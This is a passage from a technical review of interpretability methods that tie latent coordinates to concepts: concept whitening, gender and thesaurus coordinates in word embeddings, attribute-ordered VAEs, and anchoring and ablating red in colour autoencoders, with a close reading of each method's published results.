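The control in the second row shows that training coordinates to recognize concepts does not by itself put the concepts at right angles. It used a classification loss without whitening, so it provides little evidence about anchoring on a sphere with explicit separation terms.

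The ratio is the fairer measure, because whitening also makes examples of the same concept less alike. Dividing 0.05 by 0.35 suggests an average intra-concept similarity of about 0.14, compared with about 0.79 in the standard network, though this is rough arithmetic on averages. At 0.14, examples can have an average cosine similarity of at most about 0.4 with any single axis, including their own. Most of an airplane's latent vector therefore lies outside the airplane axis. This makes sense in a layer with hundreds of coordinates that must also identify the scene, whereas in the colour autoencoder pure red lies almost entirely on one coordinate.

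### How pure the axes are

Chen and colleagues also ranked test images by their activation on each concept's axis and computed the AUC, the probability that a random example of the concept ranks above a random image of something else. They tested 14 concepts at eight layers, comparing each concept with 79 other concepts. Concept whitening generally scored higher than both concept activation vectors, a related method that finds directions after training, and the best single channel of an ordinary network. At the sixteenth layer, its AUC was 0.993 for airplane, 0.966 for person and 0.906 for bed.

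An axis can have a high AUC and still carry information beyond its named concept, a problem called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates this with a small concept whitening model and suggests that it happens because each feature map is reduced to one number. The AUC depends only on that number, but later layers receive the whole map and can use any other information in it.

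What an axis represents also depends on the layer. At the second layer, the AUC for airplane was 0.818, and the images with the highest activation generally showed a white or grey object against a blue background. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours. An early layer cannot yet recognize airplanes, so the rotation aligns the axis with the closest available property. One photograph of a bed with blue covers ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis in early layers, but lower in later ones.

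Chen and colleagues present these low-level properties as discoveries about how the network builds up a concept. That is reasonable if someone looks at the images, but the axis's name can mislead anyone who trusts it. The property an axis picks out also depends on how the score is calculated. At the second layer, the "person" axis picked out dense textures when the score was the plain average of the map, and dark backgrounds with vertical lights when it was the average of regional maxima.

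### Skin lesions

In the same work, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 to predict whether a skin lesion is malignant, using a set of 9,058 images. They aligned one axis with the patient being under 20 and another with the lesion being at least 10 mm across. Balanced accuracy, which gives both diagnoses equal weight, was 72.26 per cent with concept whitening and 71.65 per cent without it. The age axis was purer than the directions found by other methods, and the size axis was about as pure as theirs.

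They then measured how much the classifier relied on each axis by shuffling that axis's values among the images and dividing the new loss by the original loss. The ratio was about 1 for age, meaning that shuffling made almost no difference. It was higher for size than for about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes, which fits the known importance of size to physicians.

The most important axis had no assigned concept. The images that activated it most suggested that it responded to lesion borders, and an irregular border is a major warning sign of melanoma. Chen and colleagues could not test this because the data had no labels for border shape. A classifier can therefore depend mainly on an axis with no assigned concept, even when it has two clean, correctly named axes.

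### Concepts that go together

Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated, but many concepts are correlated. Chen and colleagues give the example of airplanes and sky. Suppose a layer contains perfect information about both, and the two labels have a correlation of 0.6. The best compromise with uncorrelated coordinates gives each a correlation of 0.95 with its own concept and 0.32 with the other. If the labels have a correlation of 0.9, these figures become 0.85 and 0.53. Suppressing the airplane coordinate would then remove a good deal of the information about sky and leave some of the information about airplanes.

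Concepts are often correlated. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* that the concept labels in a widely used collection of bird photographs are highly correlated. They argue that a good representation should preserve such relationships, so low correlation between coordinates is a poor measure of quality.

Closely related concepts are particularly hard to separate. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, applied concept whitening to 21 classes of fruit, weeds and other agricultural objects. When they plotted images against the axes for two apple varieties, Melrose and Fuji, nearly all the images clustered at the Melrose end. They then arranged the classes in a tree, so that examples of a broad class such as "apple" also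 count toward the axes of its varieties. An extra loss keeps varieties of the same fruit apart but closer to one another than to less related classes. With these changes, the two apple varieties separated better in the plots. Classification accuracy stayed at about 69 per cent, and the evidence for better alignment consists mostly of plots and selected images.

Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which they did not test. The designer would group related concepts, allow correlations within each group, and decorrelate only the groups from one another. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* includes a similar formulation, which keeps the variance of each coordinate at 1 but allows different coordinates to be correlated, so that each can follow its assigned variable more closely.

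### Later uses

Researchers have applied concept whitening to other kinds of data with little change to the method. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) uses it in a model that predicts where a player in a Minecraft rescue game intends to go. The concepts are possible reasons for the player's choice. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) adds a concept whitening layer to a network that classifies crystals.

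*Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content* (Belo, Soares and Guimaraes, 2025) applies the idea to already trained language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The method whitens the output of the last layer, finds the main directions among harmful answers and among refusals, and rotates these directions onto the first few coordinates. As the model generates each token, the method sets the harmful coordinates to zero, then reverses the rotation and the whitening. Because the rotation is undone, zeroing a coordinate removes the same component as projecting out the original direction in the whitened space. The rotation therefore makes the directions easier to inspect, but the effect on the output depends on the whitening and the choice of directions.

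Another language model rated the method's outputs as more harmless than the unmodified model's in all 12 comparisons for Llama models, 6 of 8 for Phi-3 and 5 of 12 for Gemma. The method beat a similar one without whitening in only 17 of 32 comparisons. Removing five or more directions damaged Gemma so badly that it gave even harmless answers a very low probability.

Belo and colleagues named the axes afterwards by reading the ten answers most aligned with each one. One axis had identity theft at its positive end and bomb-making at its negative end, so zeroing that coordinate suppresses both. The original version of concept whitening has a related weakness because its objective does not control which inputs lie at the negative end of an axis. The objective places a concept's examples at the positive end, and since every whitened coordinate has mean zero, some other inputs must lie at the negative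 end.

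## Assigning single coordinates to attributes

Concept whitening rotates a whole layer. A designer can also add a loss term during training that ties a single coordinate to one attribute. This suits attributes that come in degrees, such as the thickness of a pen stroke, because the coordinate can increase as the attribute does.

### A coordinate for gender

GloVe, a widely used method for training word embeddings, starts by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together. Every word i gets a word vector wᵢ and a context vector w̃ᵢ, and training minimizes

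J_G = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)².

Here Xᵢⱼ is the count for words i and j, the b terms are learned biases for each word, and f limits the influence of very frequent pairs. The loss depends on the vectors only through their dot products, which rotating all the vectors together leaves unchanged, so GloVe does not tie gender to any particular coordinate.

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) reserved one coordinate, g, for gender and tried to keep gender out of the remaining coordinates, a. Embeddings trained on news text place "programmer" closer to "male" than to "female", and systems that use them can inherit the stereotype. If gender is confined to g, a developer can drop g from a system that filters job applications and keep it for medical research, where gender can matter.

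Their loss is J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E. The term J_D uses seed words that are male or female by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress". *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019), which reuses the lists, puts their size at 223 words for each gender. Zhao and colleagues tried two forms of J_D:

- Distance form: −|Σ g (male words) − Σ g (female words)|
- Target form: Σ (1 − g)² (male words) + Σ (−1 − g)² (female words)

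The distance form of the loss keeps falling as the groups move apart, so it needs a limit, and Zhao and colleagues kept every coordinate between −1 and 1 during training. This form also does not determine which group goes to which end. The target form pushes male words toward 1 and female words toward −1, and the push weakens as a word gets close to its target.

The last term, J_E = Σ (v · a)², penalizes gender-neutral words such as "doctor" for having a component along v, the average difference between male words and their female counterparts in the unreserved coordinates. Training recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data.

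Zhao and colleagues compared the distance form with ordinary GloVe and with a version of GloVe that had the gender direction removed from neutral words after training.

| Measure | GloVe | Gender removed after training | Reserved coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct he–she analogies, 440 questions | 80.2% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Correct he–she analogies, 40 questions with pairs absent from the seed words | 57.5% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
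| Average gender component of job titles | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| Coreference gap, in points | 30.2 | 15.7 | 20.5 |
| General analogies (Google set) | 70.8% | 70.8% | 68.9% |

Each he–she question offers four word pairs, including a correct one, such as waiter and waitress, and a stereotype, such as doctor and nurse. The result on unseen pairs is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the 40 questions combine only two unseen correct pairs with 20 stereotypes.

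A coreference system works out which noun a pronoun refers to. The coreference gap is the difference between its score on sentences that fit a stereotype about a job and its score on sentences that contradict it. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the reserved coordinate, the gap fell from 20.5 to 16.1 points, about the same as with removal after training. The remaining gap could come from gender information in the other coordinates or from the coreference system's training text.

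The reserved coordinate also captures gender associations that go beyond a word's definition. For example, "doctor" and "housekeeper" lean toward different ends of it. This helps if the developer intends to drop the coordinate, but it would mislead anyone who interprets it as a word's grammatical or dictionary gender.

The method changes how embeddings are trained, so it cannot repair existing ones, as *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out. Zhao and colleagues expect it to work in any language for which someone can supply seed words. The review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) expresses less confidence about languages with grammatical gender.

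### A coordinate for every thesaurus heading

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, gave all 300 coordinates of a GloVe embedding a meaning. They divided *Roget's Thesaurus* into 300 groups of related words, such as "warfare", "food" and "teaching", and assigned one coordinate to each. Whenever training processes a pair of words that occur together, it adds 0.1 × g(x) to the squared error for each group that either word belongs to, where x is the word's value on that group's coordinate and

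g(x) = ½ e^(−2x) if x < 0.5, and 1 / (4ex) otherwise.

| Value on the coordinate | Added cost g(x) | Strength of the upward push |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.69 | 7.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The push is always upward, but it weakens once the value is well above zero, and the ordinary GloVe loss then mostly determines the word's position. With e^(−x), which decays more slowly, GloVe did not converge properly, and functions that decayed much faster had too little effect.

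The groups contain 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary, and a listed word belongs to two groups on average, so each coordinate has about 110 listed words on average. Unlisted words also moved to suitable coordinates because GloVe gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. For example, "mujahideen" and "insurgency" scored high on the warfare coordinate although neither was on its list.

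Şenel and colleagues tested whether people could recognize the coordinates' meanings by showing five participants sets of five words. In each set, four words had high values on a coordinate and one had a low value, and the participant had to find the odd one out. The average score rose from 28 per cent with ordinary GloVe to 71 per cent. Guessing would be expected to score 20 per cent.

The modified embeddings remained useful for other tasks. Their average correlation with human similarity ratings over 13 data sets rose from 0.552 to 0.579, and accuracy on analogies barely changed (71.0 and 71.2 per cent). They also scored 78.3 per cent on classifying film reviews, but the size of that gain is unclear because Şenel and colleagues report 72.6 per cent for ordinary GloVe in one comparison and 77.3 per cent in another.

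Şenel and colleagues also tried a simple alternative that starts from a trained embedding. It averages the vectors in each thesaurus group and uses a word's dot products with the 300 averages as the word's new coordinates. On an automatic measure of interpretability, it did about as well as their own method in one setting and better in another. But the correlation with similarity ratings fell to 0.252, and accuracy on analogies about meaning fell from 78.9 to 12.4 per cent. The group averages are not at right angles to one another, so the dot products distort the angles between words. A rotation fitted to the thesaurus groups would avoid this distortion and make a fairer comparison, but they did not test one.

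Some coordinates turned out badly. The highest-ranked word for "taste" was "polish", and the list below it included "Kraków", "Warsaw" and "Przeworsk", the name of an ancient culture in what is now Poland. The likely cause is that lowercasing the text gives "polish", meaning refinement, the same spelling as the nationality. A label on a word applies to all its senses, so it can pull an unrelated concept onto the coordinate.

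### Keeping examples in order

For an attribute such as stroke thickness, a designer may care only that thicker strokes have higher values on the assigned coordinate. *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders* (Pati and Lerch, 2020) introduced a loss based on this requirement.

The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent coordinate, whereas an ordinary encoder outputs a single latent vector. During training, a latent vector is drawn at random from this distribution, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the input from it. A second loss term, the KL divergence, penalizes distributions that differ from a standard bell curve centred on zero. The random draws tend to make nearby latent vectors decode to similar outputs, and the KL term keeps the distributions close together. As a result, the decoder can turn a random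 draw from the bell curve into a realistic new example.

Neither term determines which coordinate represents which attribute. Pati and Lerch add a third, computed for every pair of examples i and j in a batch:

|tanh(δ(zᵢ − zⱼ)) − sgn(aᵢ − aⱼ)|.

Here z is the value on the chosen coordinate, a is the attribute value, and δ is a constant that the designer sets. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zero. The loss is the average over all pairs.

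Suppose three handwritten digits, A, B and C, have strokes 2, 3 and 6 pixels thick, and the encoder currently puts them at 0.5, −0.2 and 1 on the thickness coordinate. A and B are therefore in the wrong order. Let δ = 1.

| Pair | Sign of thickness difference | Coordinate difference | tanh | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 1 | −0.7 | −0.60 | 1.60 |
| C − A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| C − B | 1 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

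The reversed pairs have the same errors, and each digit paired with itself has an error of 0, so the average over all nine entries is 0.51. Adding up the slopes for each digit gives a downward push of 1.42 on A and upward pushes of 0.33 on B and 1.09 on C. Moving each digit by half its push puts A, B and C at −0.21, −0.04 and 1.55. They are now in the right order, and the loss has fallen to 0.21.

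Most of the remaining loss comes from A and B, which are in order but close together. The loss therefore rewards a clear gap as well as the right order, while the KL term limits how far the values can spread. The loss does not depend on how much the strokes differ in thickness, so if C's stroke were 60 pixels thick instead of 6, every number in the example would stay the same.

When two digits are equally thick, the sign of their difference in thickness is 0, and their error is smallest when their coordinates are also equal. This may be why the loss does not suit binary attributes, a limitation that Pati and Lerch acknowledge but do not explain. Every pair with the same label would be a tie, so the loss would push all examples with that label toward the same coordinate.

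Another weakness is that the worst mistakes can be slow to correct, because tanh is steepest at zero and almost flat more than 2 or 3 from zero. When δ = 1, a pair with a coordinate difference of −3 has nearly the largest possible error but gets only about 1 per cent of the maximum gradient. The same problem can occur with a red colour on the far side of the sphere from its anchor.

Pati and Lerch tested the method on images of simple shapes, 70,000 handwritten digits, and short melodies from Bach chorales and folk tunes. The method clearly outperformed a variational autoencoder trained without attribute values on most measures of how well individual coordinates represented individual attributes. This comparison shows that the attribute values helped, but not whether the ordering loss uses them better than another supervised method would.

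The gains were smaller on a measure that compares an attribute's most informative coordinate with its second most informative one, and Pati and Lerch conclude that other coordinates still share information about the attributes. Correlated attributes also caused problems, as they do in concept whitening. In the folk tunes, rhythmic complexity had a correlation of about 0.89 with the number of notes. The coordinate assigned to rhythmic complexity predicted it with a score of 0.83, compared with about 0.99 for the other attributes. Changing an attribute sometimes moved a melody out of key, but this problem tended to ease when Pati and Lerch trained a separate model for each attribute.

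An earlier method, *GLSR-VAE* (2017), ties changes along a latent direction to changes in an attribute of the decoder's output, but it needs a differentiable formula for the attribute. The ordering loss only compares attribute values, so those values can come from any source, including human ratings. *Attri-VAE* (2022) applies the same loss to medical images.

### One axis of a data map

Dimension reduction methods turn high-dimensional data into a flat map for plotting. Many different maps of the same data are about equally good, and whole clusters can move or rotate between them. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data*, use this freedom to choose a map whose horizontal axis follows a concept. A network computes each point's position, and an added loss term compares pairs of labelled points that are not close neighbours in the original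 data:

(ỹᵢ − ỹⱼ − (l̃ᵢ − l̃ⱼ))².

Here ỹ is the horizontal position and l̃ is the label, both standardized to comparable scales. This term is stricter than one that only preserves order. For the three digits above, it is lowest when the gap between B and C is three times the gap between A and B, because the thickness differences are 3 and 1.

Sun and colleagues numbered the classes in a collection of clothing images from feet to head, and the map arranged them in that order from left to right. They used labels for only 10 per cent of the points in their main experiments, and the quality of the maps stayed largely the same. However, they also aligned maps of cells with the index numbers of the cell types, which have no obvious order, so an axis can follow the designer's numbering even if the numbering means little.

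The weight of the added term was also harder to set with few labels. On handwritten digits, a high weight broke up the clusters when labels were scarce, and the fewer the labels, the lower the weight at which this happened.

### Direction, value and order

The anchor term pulls a whole vector toward a direction, while the losses in this section act on one coordinate. The difference matters when the vector has many coordinates. For example, a vector with 1 on the gender coordinate and 0.1 on each of 299 others satisfies the target form of J_D perfectly, but its cosine similarity to the gender axis is only about 0.5. An anchor would still pull it toward the axis and shrink the other coordinates relative to the gender coordinate.

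| Method | What the loss favours | Labels in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | Pointing in a given direction | "Red" on fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples |
| Zhao and colleagues, target form | A given value, 1 or −1 | 446 seed words, plus a set of neutral words |
| Şenel and colleagues | A high value, with no fixed target | 16,242 words in 300 groups |
| Sun and colleagues | Differences in proportion to the labels | A value for 10% of points |
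| Pati and Lerch | The same order as the attribute | A value for every example |

Pati and Lerch had a value for every example because simple programs computed the attributes or the data set already included them. A designer could apply their formula to only the labelled examples, and Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues needed only about 100 labelled examples for a different loss. But a loss that compares pairs uses scarce labels inefficiently, because if 10 per cent of examples have labels, only about 1 per cent of pairs have two.

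Labels in the colour autoencoder are so rare that two labelled reds would appear in the same batch only about twice in the entire run. The anchor term can use each label on its own because it compares the labelled example with a fixed target.

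## Keeping other content out of the chosen direction

The anchor term brings red to its target, but other colours can still lie along the same axis. Fraser and Wielopolski tested how much this matters for two ways of removing red: suppression, which changes the latent vector while the network runs, and weight ablation, which is permanent. They first used colour autoencoders trained with attraction alone, then ones trained with extra terms that repel colours from red's axis.

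Each experiment consisted of 60 training runs with different random seeds. The measure of damage is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the input and output colours averaged over the red, green and blue channels. For example, if pure red (1, 0, 0) comes out as black (0, 0, 0), the error is 1/3. Before any intervention, the models described below had errors of about 0.001 or less on every test colour.

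### Suppression with attraction alone

The first model has four latent coordinates. One term anchors red to the first axis, and another attracts vivid colours to the plane of the first two. Suppressing red raised the error on red to 0.284 and left the errors on lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white unchanged. Fraser and Wielopolski's main results table covers only these seven colours, but their notebook *Experiment 2.4.1* covers 17, including red's neighbours.

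| Colour | Increase in error, suppression | Increase in error, weight ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Lime, purple | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0.035 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.034 |
| Teal | 0 | 0.140 |
| Azure | 0 | 0.153 |
| Cyan | 0 | 0.341 |
| Black, three greys, white | 0 | 0 |

Suppression therefore damages orange and pink about half as much as red. Fraser and Wielopolski consider this correct, since orange is partly red, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to remove red and keep orange.

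The formula in the main text of the paper, ẑ − (ẑ · v)v, does not explain why suppression spares cyan, because it removes the component along v whether that component is positive or negative. Cyan lies opposite red, near (−1, 0, 0, 0), so this formula would move it almost to the origin, just as it does red. The appendix gives a different formula:

ẑ′ = ẑ − h(α)(ẑ · v)v, where α = max(0, ẑ · v).

The function h sets how strong the suppression is, and a designer can make it zero below a chosen alignment so that only colours close to red change. Because α is zero for every vector on the far side of the sphere, cyan can stay unchanged. According to the appendix, the main text uses h(α) = α, but that would remove only half the component from a vector with an alignment of 0.5, so the two formulas also differ on red's side of the sphere.

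The code shows that the version of suppression used for the results removed the whole component on red's side and nothing on the other side. The suppression function in *Experiment 2.1* limits α to values between 0 and 1, and *Experiment 2.4.1* sets the strength to 1 wherever α is positive. The measurements agree with this, since suppression left the error for cyan, teal, azure, green and blue unchanged to nine decimal places, although ablation shows that all five depend on the first coordinate.

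A developer who implements the formula in the main text should therefore expect it to damage cyan. The one-sided version avoids this but is not linear, so it has to remain a separate step while the model runs. The two-sided version is linear, so a developer could build it into the decoder by replacing the decoder's first weight matrix W with W − Wvvᵀ. When v is the first axis, this sets the first column of W to zero.

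### Weight ablation with attraction alone

Weight ablation sets that column to zero, along with the encoder weights and bias that produce the first coordinate. This removes both ends of the axis, so it damaged cyan about as much as red, and teal and azure about as much as orange and pink. In *Experiment 2.6*, Fraser and Wielopolski had predicted high errors for both red and cyan because they saw the axis as a warmth dimension with those colors at opposite ends.

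The term that attracts vivid colours to a plane is not the main cause of the rise in cyan's error under ablation, although it encourages a colour wheel on which cyan is opposite red. Fraser and Wielopolski also trained a model with only the red anchor, in *Experiment 2.5.1*. In that model, ablation raised cyan's error by 0.25, while suppression raised red's error by 0.23 and again spared cyan.

Ablation also differs from suppression because it acts before the network normalizes the latent vector. The following example uses three coordinates and invented numbers.

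| | Red | Orange | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | (3, 0.04, 0.03) | (1.8, 2.4, 0) | (−3, −0.03, 0.04) |
| After normalization | (1.00, 0.013, 0.010) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−1.00, −0.010, 0.013) |
| With one-sided suppression | (0, 0.013, 0.010) | (0, 0.8, 0) | unchanged |
| With weight ablation | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −0.6, 0.8) |

Suppression leaves red's vector close to the origin. The decoder never received such short vectors in training, and its output there depends mostly on its biases. Ablation leaves only a tiny remainder of red's vector, which normalization then rescales to length 1. This puts red at an ordinary point on the sphere, and the decoder outputs the colour it produces for that point.

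A third intervention helps separate the two differences. It rotates every vector on red's side of the sphere until it is almost at right angles to red, keeping its length at 1. (Fraser and Wielopolski call this "repulsion", which is unrelated to the loss terms described below.) In the four-coordinate model, it raised the error by 0.333 for red, 0.135 for orange and 0.144 for pink, almost the same as ablation, and it did not affect cyan. The higher error for red under ablation therefore comes from keeping the vector at length 1, and the damage to cyan comes from acting on both ends of the axis.

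### Terms that repel other colours

To make ablation selective, Fraser and Wielopolski added two regularizers. The anti-anchor term penalizes vectors that point toward a forbidden direction, in this case the one opposite red:

Ω_anti-anchor = max(0, ẑ · (−v)) = max(0, −ẑ₁).

The anti-subspace term penalizes any use of a reserved set of coordinates D:

Ω_anti-subspace = Σ ẑᵢ² over all i in D, which is ẑ₁² when D = {1}.

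Both terms apply to every sample, so they need no labels. They act on latent vectors, whereas gradient routing, a related method, restricts which weights a sample can update.

| First coordinate of ẑ | Anti-anchor penalty | Anti-subspace penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (red's target) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| −1 (opposite red) | 1 | 1 |

The anti-anchor term is better at clearing the last traces of colour from the far end, because its penalty shrinks only in proportion to the coordinate. It also has no effect on red. The anti-subspace term clears both ends, but it works against the anchor term by pushing red away from its target.

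The training schedule resolves this conflict by clearing other content from the axis before the anchor term dominates. In this model's notebook, *Experiment 2.9.1*, the anti-subspace weight starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.05 by update 248, 0.003 by update 750 and zero by update 1,425.

A rough calculation shows why the weight has to fall so far. When pure red is at an angle θ from its target, the anchor term pulls it in with a strength of λ_anchor sin θ, but only on the occasions when it has a label, which is about 8 per cent of the time. The anti-subspace term always pushes it out, with a strength of 2 λ_anti-subspace sin θ cos θ. Close to the target, the average pull is stronger only if

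0.08 λ_anchor > 2 λ_anti-subspace,

so the anti-subspace weight has to be less than 4 per cent of the anchor weight. This leaves out reconstruction and the pull from other labelled colours that share the same encoder weights, so the real threshold will differ.

### Why four coordinates were not enough

Fraser and Wielopolski's first attempt, *Experiment 2.8*, kept the latent space at four coordinates and used an anti-anchor term to repel colours from (−1, 0, 0, 0). As they explain in *Experiment 2.9*, the term kept colours away from that point, but ablation then removed far more than red. They suspected that the model had too many constraints to satisfy, so they added a fifth latent coordinate and more layers.

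Counting degrees of freedom suggests that the fifth coordinate was essential. A colour needs three degrees of freedom. Ablating one of four coordinates leaves three, and normalization removes one more degree of freedom, so the remaining unit vectors lie on the two-dimensional surface of an ordinary sphere. A continuous encoder cannot give every colour its own point there, even without red and its close neighbours, because the remaining colours still fill a three-dimensional region. Regularizers can influence which colours are confused with one another, but they cannot prevent the confusion. With five coordinates, ablation leaves three degrees of freedom, which is enough.

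The new model had five latent coordinates, and its encoder and decoder each had two hidden layers of 10 units. It used only the red label. Ablation now raised red's error by 0.343 and left cyan intact.

| Colour | Increase in error, suppression | Increase in error, weight ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.036 | 0.024 |
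| Magenta | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Cyan | 0 | 0 |
| Other 11 colours | 0.002 or less | 0.002 or less |

Ablating the first axis still damages orange and pink substantially, so the axis is not exclusive to pure red. Fraser and Wielopolski write in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* that cyan and the other colours show no measurable degradation, which is true of the seven colours in their main table but not of all 17.

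It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the repulsion terms, since the model gained a latent coordinate and a hidden layer on each side at the same time. The published experiments don't include a five-coordinate model trained without repulsion. Without repulsion, nothing in training would specifically keep cyan away from the far end of red's axis, so the terms probably help, but a direct comparison would show by how much.

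### What error to expect when red is gone

Fraser and Wielopolski compare red's error with two theoretical values. For suppression, they assume that the decoder produces middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), when it receives almost no signal. The error for red is then

((1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²) / 3 = 1/4.

For ablation, they assume that red lands in a random direction and comes out as a random colour (r, g, b), with each channel uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The averages of (1 − r)², g² and b² are then all 1/3, so the expected error is also 1/3.

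These two values, which the paper calls theoretical bounds, are better understood as predictions that depend on what the decoder does with the altered vector. Errors can fall on either side of them. The measured errors of 0.284 and 0.343 are above the predictions, while suppression in the five-coordinate model gave 0.213, which is below. The highest possible error for red is 1, which would occur if the decoder produced cyan instead.

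Suppressed red came out as middle grey, as assumed, in an early model, *Experiment 2.2*, but as dark grey in the published four-coordinate model. A grey of brightness g has an error of ((1 − g)² + 2g²)/3, and among dark greys an error of 0.284 corresponds to a brightness of about 0.08. No grey can have an error below 2/9, or about 0.22, so the error of 0.213 in the five-coordinate model means that suppressed red came out with a slight reddish tint. The tint could be the colour that this decoder produces near the origin, so it doesn't show that information about red survived.

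The match with 1/3 is also weaker evidence of a random output than it appears. In the four-coordinate model, red's total error after ablation was 0.3333333. Red probably came out as black, yellow or magenta, each of which differs from red in exactly one channel and would give an error of 1/3. Even if ablation sent red in a uniformly random direction, the decoder would not necessarily turn those directions into evenly distributed colours.

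In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser and Wielopolski say that one advantage of their method is that geometry limits the side effects of ablation. The 1/3 figure cannot provide such a limit, because it concerns red itself. A limit on the effects of suppression must account for the decoder. If moving the latent vector by a distance d changes the output by at most Ld, then suppression changes the output by at most L|ẑ · v|. This bound is zero for colours at right angles to red, so suppression leaves them unchanged. Calculating it for other colours requires their alignment with red and a value for L, which Fraser and Wielopolski do not report.

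### The best run and the other 59

All the errors above come from the best of 60 runs. To rank the runs, Fraser and Wielopolski measured how well a colour's similarity to red predicts its error after the intervention. The similarity is 1 for pure red and decreases with differences in hue, saturation and brightness. For vivid colours it falls to 0 a quarter turn from red on the colour wheel, so orange has a similarity of 2/3.

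For suppression, Fraser and Wielopolski expected the error to follow the square of a colour's similarity to red. Suppression moves a latent vector by a distance equal to its alignment with red. If the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the output changes in proportion, and squaring that change gives the error. The relationship holds only if a colour's alignment with red in the latent space matches its similarity to red, which training is supposed to achieve. For ablation, the error followed the cube of the similarity. They suggest that renormalization is responsible but have not derived the cubic relationship.

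The score is R², the proportion of the variation in error that the squared or cubed similarity explains.

| Intervention | Lowest | Mean ± standard deviation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, four-coordinate model | 0.88 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Weight ablation, five-coordinate model | 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.98 |

Fraser and Wielopolski chose the models to report in two steps. They first discarded any run that another run matched or beat on R², reconstruction and placement of the concepts, then picked the remaining run with the highest R². The run with the highest R² of all 60 always survives the first step, so they effectively picked the best run on the score they report. The means are a better guide for someone who can train only once, and they show that suppression is dependable but ablation is not. In at least one run, the error after ablation was almost unrelated to redness.

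Poor anchoring does not appear to explain the weak ablation results. The highest anchor loss among the 60 five-coordinate models was 0.030, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees between red and its target. The anti-anchor loss never exceeded 0.0005, so few colours had returned to the far end. Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the variation to renormalization. In the earlier example, red's position after ablation depended entirely on a remainder of (0.04, 0.03), which no loss term controls. They suggest replacing the removed component with an optimized constant, which would give the designer some control over what the model produces in place of red.

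R² is also an imperfect measure of selectivity. An intervention that destroyed pure red and left orange untouched would score lower than one that damaged orange in proportion to its redness. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so an intervention that barely affected red could still score close to 1. R² therefore has to be read together with the errors for individual colours.

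### Removing hue altogether

Fraser and Wielopolski also removed a concept that takes up two dimensions. They trained a four-coordinate model whose only concept term attracted vivid colours to the first two coordinates, then ablated both. For comparison, they suppressed the same two coordinates, this time removing both positive and negative components. The last column below shows the lowest error that any grey output could give.

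| Colour | Increase in error, suppression | Increase in error, weight ablation | Lowest error for a grey output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Lime | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Cyan | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Purple | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Black, grey, white | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both interventions damaged every vivid colour in the table and spared the greys. In an earlier run, *Experiment 2.7*, ablation made the output entirely greyscale. Suppression in the later model was less complete. The errors of 0.18 for red and 0.14 for lime are lower than any grey could give, so both colours kept some tint.

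Red, green and blue became darker greys, while yellow, cyan and magenta became lighter ones. Fraser and Wielopolski explain this with the cube of possible colours. If the cube stands on its black corner with white at the top, red, green and blue are a third of the way up, and yellow, cyan and magenta are two thirds. Colours that lose their hue move toward the vertical line between black and white, and red, green and blue start closer to black.

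This model needed no repulsion terms, even though it had only four coordinates. Opposite hues could lie at opposite ends of an axis because the aim was to remove both ends. Ablating two of the four coordinates leaves unit vectors on a circle, which has one degree of freedom. That is enough for the greys because they differ only in brightness.

### Whether the removal is permanent

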